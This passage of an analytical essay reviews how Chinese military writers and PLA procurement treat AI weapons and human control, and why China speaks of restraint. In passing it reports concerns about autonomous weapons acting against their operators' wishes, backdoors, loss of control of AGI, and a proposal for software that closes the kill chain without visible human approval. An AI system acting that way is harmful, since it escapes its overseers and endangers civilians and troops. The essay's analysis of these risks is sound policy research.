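### How often military writers discuss the danger

The difference between these findings is more likely due to the choice of texts than to Chinese writers ceasing to worry between 2020 and 2025. An author who writes about AI and "strategic stability" will probably mention instability, so Bresnick's search terms favoured worried authors. RAND's list includes *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an engineer explaining how drones keep formation has little reason to discuss how wars escalate.

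The RAND finding is also compatible with continued interest in the subject. In the middle of the period that RAND covered, PLA Daily printed a full page by Rong and Hu on AGI, including the possibility of losing control of it. The many studies of AI and nuclear forces that The New York Times reviewed in 2026 also show this interest.

Takagi's sample is the most useful for judging proportions, because he took every article of one kind from one newspaper. But he counted only the uses that authors proposed for AI. He found 40 articles on military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence what people think and feel, and 10 on battlefield awareness. For the dangers he writes only "many" or "some", so his study cannot show what share of authors raised ethics or loss of control. Lim's count of articles that promise a human commander the final say comes closer to measuring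 how common such concerns are, but that promise is a reassurance and may appear in an article that mentions no danger.

Takagi's figures show that PLA theorists took more interest in AI for decision-making than in unmanned weapons. The diplomats in Geneva have therefore spent years on the subject that these theorists write about less often.

### Problems to solve

According to Takagi, PLA Daily warned in 2023 that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' wishes, that faulty training data might cause malfunctions, and that fighting might move faster than politicians could follow. Some articles added that AI has no empathy and doesn't understand the laws of war, so it might kill innocent people indiscriminately. The paper called for regulating the machines and keeping a human in the loop.

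One argument in the sample shows how a writer can admit such problems without being deterred by them. London in the early twentieth century had 300,000 horses, and their manure was a major social problem that seemed to have no solution until cars replaced the horses. The argument holds that many difficulties of conventional war may likewise stop mattering once AI creates new forms of war. This is a poor guide to safety, because cars brought new problems, such as crashes and polluted air. An army that expects new technology to remove its old problems also needs to ask which new ones it will bring.

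The writers in Bresnick's sample are more specific about what could go wrong. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI systems. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, so a program trained on them may behave differently in battle. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some data on paper. Others pointed out that an enemy can design inputs to fool a neural network, and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. They feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians or Chinese troops, or start a war by mistake.

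Nearly all their recommendations are for better engineering, including simulated data, programs that learn from fewer examples, common technical standards, and testing each drone individually before it joins a swarm. Bresnick found at least one expert who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI, and another source that said concerns about control make it necessary to restrict its deployment. His study contains no stronger arguments for restraint. He concludes that the writers as a group still appear to favour building the weapons, because success would give the PLA its best chance of winning.

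Wang and colleagues found the same approach in later writing. PLA authors worried about hidden backdoors, false answers from language models and officers who know too little about AI, and they proposed detection tools and training courses. Oppenheimer's committee recommended giving up the hydrogen bomb, but none of the three studies reports an author who wanted the PLA to give up a type of AI weapon altogether.

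If the danger is a technical fault, human control may only be a temporary remedy. Takagi reports the view that humans will remain supreme on the battlefield for the foreseeable future because AI cannot surpass human intelligence before a "technological singularity". Other articles in his sample describe how the human role might shrink in stages. A language model would first help a commander find similar historical battles, then draft whole operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. An officer who supports human control only because machines are weak will need another reason once they improve, and they have improved a great deal since 2023.

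Some Chinese writers have another reason. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for what it does.

Another argument for building the weapons is humanitarian. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) describes the work of Pang Hongliang of China's National Defence University, who foresees great powers fighting mainly with robots, in deserts or at sea, far from towns. Such wars might kill fewer people. But Pang also expects autonomous weapons to make force cheaper, so that advanced powers will use it more often against weaker ones. If he is right on both points, each war between great powers might become less deadly while the number of wars rises, and wars against weaker countries might still be fought where people live.

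### Weapons on parade and weapons in service

Beijing displayed its progress at a military parade on 3 September 2025. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets among the equipment shown. Before the parade, state media had praised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. According to Wang and colleagues, *People's Daily* gave one example that was a weapon, unmanned combat systems, and two that were not: simulations for rehearsing the parade and AI for registering and monitoring the equipment.

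A parade can show that a vehicle exists and that the government wants people to see it, but it shows almost nothing about the vehicle's autonomy, which depends on software. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) said that the extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite such displays.

Purchasing documents give more detail about what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests, including one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the contracts were small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think many were trials, and they don't know which ones produced anything that works. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced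 U.S. Compute* describes a newer request for a system built on a DeepSeek model that would command a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, October 2025), a Reuters report, covers hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that could, with little human help, recognize and track targets and fly in formation. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. In November 2024 the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them, or whether companies had built all the products in the documents.

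| Stage | Examples | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | Unmanned vehicles and combat aircraft at the 2025 parade | The hardware exists, but its autonomy is unknown |
| Requested or patented | Scouting robot dogs, target-tracking drones, command systems for unmanned clusters | The PLA or its suppliers are interested |
| Tested or used in drills | A swarm of more than 200 drones, armed robot dogs | Some equipment works outside the laboratory |
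| In reported use | AI for managing military warehouses | Units have adopted it, mainly for logistics |

Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that units were using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of swarms and faster attacks in PLA publications up to July 2025. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarms on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. None of these sources documents a weapon in PLA service that selects and attacks people without human approval.

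China's conduct therefore does not clearly break its promises. Its 2018 proposal would have banned the use of autonomous weapons but not their development, and it never came into force, so neither a patent nor a parade violates it. But the systems the PLA wants may not leave room for the human control it describes. If all 200 drones found a target at once and the operator spent ten seconds checking each, the last drone would wait more than half an hour. An army that built the swarm for speed would be under strong pressure to let the operator approve the targets as a group.

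Some officers already describe attacks with no obvious point at which a person would intervene. On 23 January 2025, two days after Rong and Hu's page on AGI, PLA Daily carried an article by Gao Kai and Chen Liang of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command. They imagined a system of "order dispatch" (派单), the term Chinese delivery apps use for assigning jobs to couriers. Headquarters would issue a list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain", in RAND's translation. The passage that Wang and colleagues quote does not mention anyone approving the strikes. The article is signed commentary and, like Rong and Hu's caution, is not PLA policy.

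China talks about control while building weapons that make it harder, but this is weak evidence that China is unusually deceptive, because other military powers do the same. The United States promoted responsible military AI in a 2023 political declaration, and Reuters reports that it was aiming to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the United States and China both opted out of a joint declaration on military AI, according to a Reuters report listed in Ellis's bibliography. Russian military scholars warn about the ethics of AI in combat but consider it essential, according to Puranen and Kukkola.

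Outsiders can more easily measure the gap between stated policy and actual weapons in the United States, because a journalist or a member of Congress can compare a new drone with the Pentagon's published directive. If the PLA still has no public equivalent, foreigners can compare Chinese weapons only with general promises.

### Three explanations for the language of restraint

Officers might talk about restraint because they are worried, because it embarrasses the United States, or because the Party wants to keep command of its own forces. A single statement can reflect all three motives, but each would lead to different behaviour.

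#### Sincere concern

The commentary is good evidence that many Chinese specialists distrust current AI. Chinese writers warn colleagues about China's own weapons, as a worried officer would, even when foreigners are unlikely to be listening. The papers that Bresnick read were in Chinese and addressed local defence experts, and their authors risked their careers if they criticized the PLA too openly. Officers also have an obvious interest in weapons that don't kill their own troops.

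The commentary is weaker evidence that the PLA would accept a disadvantage to reduce the danger. A tender requiring software to hold fire until an officer had confirmed the target would be more persuasive, as would a cancelled project or a published minimum time for checking a target. Neither Reuters nor Probasco and colleagues report such a requirement, though they don't say they looked for one.

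#### Pressure on the United States

If Chinese military writers aim to put pressure on Washington, they will probably condemn American weapons but not similar Chinese ones. A 2024 article by Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and Huo Jianglei fits this pattern fairly well. They warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. They also expected clusters of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in war, but Wang and colleagues quote no comparable warning from them about Chinese clusters.

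PLA media have also defended a technology company's restraint when it suited them. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of its AI in February 2025, Junzhengping Studio, an official PLA social media account, called the decision a risk to the world and cautioned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Thirteen months later, Jiang Bin's statement left out Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons. That refusal should have interested PLA media as much as Google's policy change if they cared consistently about what AI companies permit.

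A comparison with Russia also supports the diplomatic explanation. Puranen and Kukkola analysed Chinese and Russian books, journals and newspaper articles from 2014 to October 2024. Chinese writers mostly saw AI as an opportunity to leap ahead of the United States, while Russian writers saw it more as a threat and gave more attention to deterrence and strategic stability. If military fear produced support for arms control, Russia should support it more than China does. Yet Russia has resisted almost any new measure on autonomous weapons, while China endorses a ban in principle. Two countries are too few to settle the matter, but something besides its officers' anxiety evidently shapes China's diplomacy.

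Ellis's thesis devotes about four pages to the need for human control in China's domestic texts and about two to the same theme in its international ones. Page counts are a crude measure, but China clearly does not reserve the theme for foreigners. This complicates Ellis's argument that China tailors its language to each audience as a hedge. The tailoring would have to be in the wording and emphasis. Showing that it was intentional would require something like drafting instructions, or a series of domestic texts that changed whenever the diplomats' needs did.

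#### The Party's command of its forces

An officer concerned mainly with Party authority would care more about who gives the order than about who dies. He would insist on control by commanders, as PLA Daily usually does, and say less about the operator's conscience or the civilian's rights. Concern for Party authority explains Chinese writers' wording well, including the principle of Party-led human control that *China and the Ethics of Military AI* finds in the domestic debate.

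But the Party's wish for control can also be a reason to automate. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for such weaknesses, and Lim makes a similar argument about Xi's purges. A leader who distrusts his officers may prefer a program that recommends the same approved plan to all of them. He would still want a human in command, but might be content to give that human very little discretion.

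If the Party feared losing control to machines, one might also expect research on keeping them in line with the Party. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles about making military AI "politically reliable", although other parts of the government have introduced rules on the political content of AI output. They suggest that the PLA may assume its systems are already politically reliable. The subject could also be too sensitive for open journals, so the lack of articles is only weak evidence that the Party doesn't fear losing control.

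Xi could have agreed with Biden in 2024 to keep AI from deciding on a nuclear launch because he feared accidents, wanted diplomatic credit or wished to protect his own authority, so the agreement does not show which motive mattered most. Limits on the software that proposes targets for conventional weapons would be a better test. If Washington offered to accept such limits and open its own systems to checks, a government mainly worried about accidents should be interested. One that mainly wanted to put pressure on Washington would probably add new conditions. One that cared most about protecting its leader's authority might accept the limits but refuse to let foreigners inspect how orders pass down its chain of command.

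The evidence for concern about reliability is strong because it comes from specialists criticizing technology that their own side wants. But that concern doesn't explain why spokespeople direct their sharpest warnings at the United States, or why so many texts treat human control as a matter of rank. The other two explanations fit those features better.

### What open sources leave out

Censorship affects both the cautious and the aggressive texts. An author who thinks a Chinese weapon is dangerous may not be able to say so directly. Bresnick dealt with this by treating a recommendation as a sign of a weakness, so that a call for better testing counted as evidence that testing was poor. The method is sensible, but it can exaggerate the weaknesses, since engineers recommend improvements to good systems too. Censors can also remove whole articles, and outside researchers cannot count the missing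 ones.

RAND's finding of "little attention" to escalation has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA researchers may not care about escalation, may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or may leave it to civilian safety specialists. A PLA that ignored escalation would be far more dangerous than one that discussed it in secret, but the open journals would look much the same in either case. For some articles, the team could read only an abstract or summary, where an engineer would be unlikely to mention an ethical doubt.

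The Chinese word 目标 can mean a military target or any object a sensor is looking for, so translation can change a technology's apparent purpose. A request for 目标检测 (target or object detection) might concern aiming a missile or tracking harmless debris in orbit. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the space requests they list under targeting may be for harmless uses. They translated the documents with a language model and checked the Chinese originals during their analysis. Other people cannot easily repeat that check, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld the citations due to the sensitivity of the material.

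Foreign readers also tend to treat signed articles as policy. Takagi concludes that "the PLA is deeply aware" of AI's dangers, and he explains what the PLA believes about new forms of war. His evidence is a collection of theory articles in PLA Daily, so a safer conclusion is that editors allowed many authors to describe the dangers. He also writes that the 2017 Party Congress did not mention intelligentization, but Bresnick cites Xi's speech there, which told the PLA to speed it up. This mistake doesn't affect Takagi's counts, but it makes the PLA's interest look more recent than it is.

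The largest gap in the evidence concerns secret programmes. Public tenders help the PLA find new commercial suppliers, but a secret weapons project would probably use trusted state firms, which it could hire without advertising. The PLA may therefore have more capable autonomous weapons than any of these studies could detect. It may also have stricter rules than outsiders know about. The published articles, patents and tenders would be compatible with a classified order that let commanders release a swarm without approving its targets, or with one that required two officers to confirm every strike.
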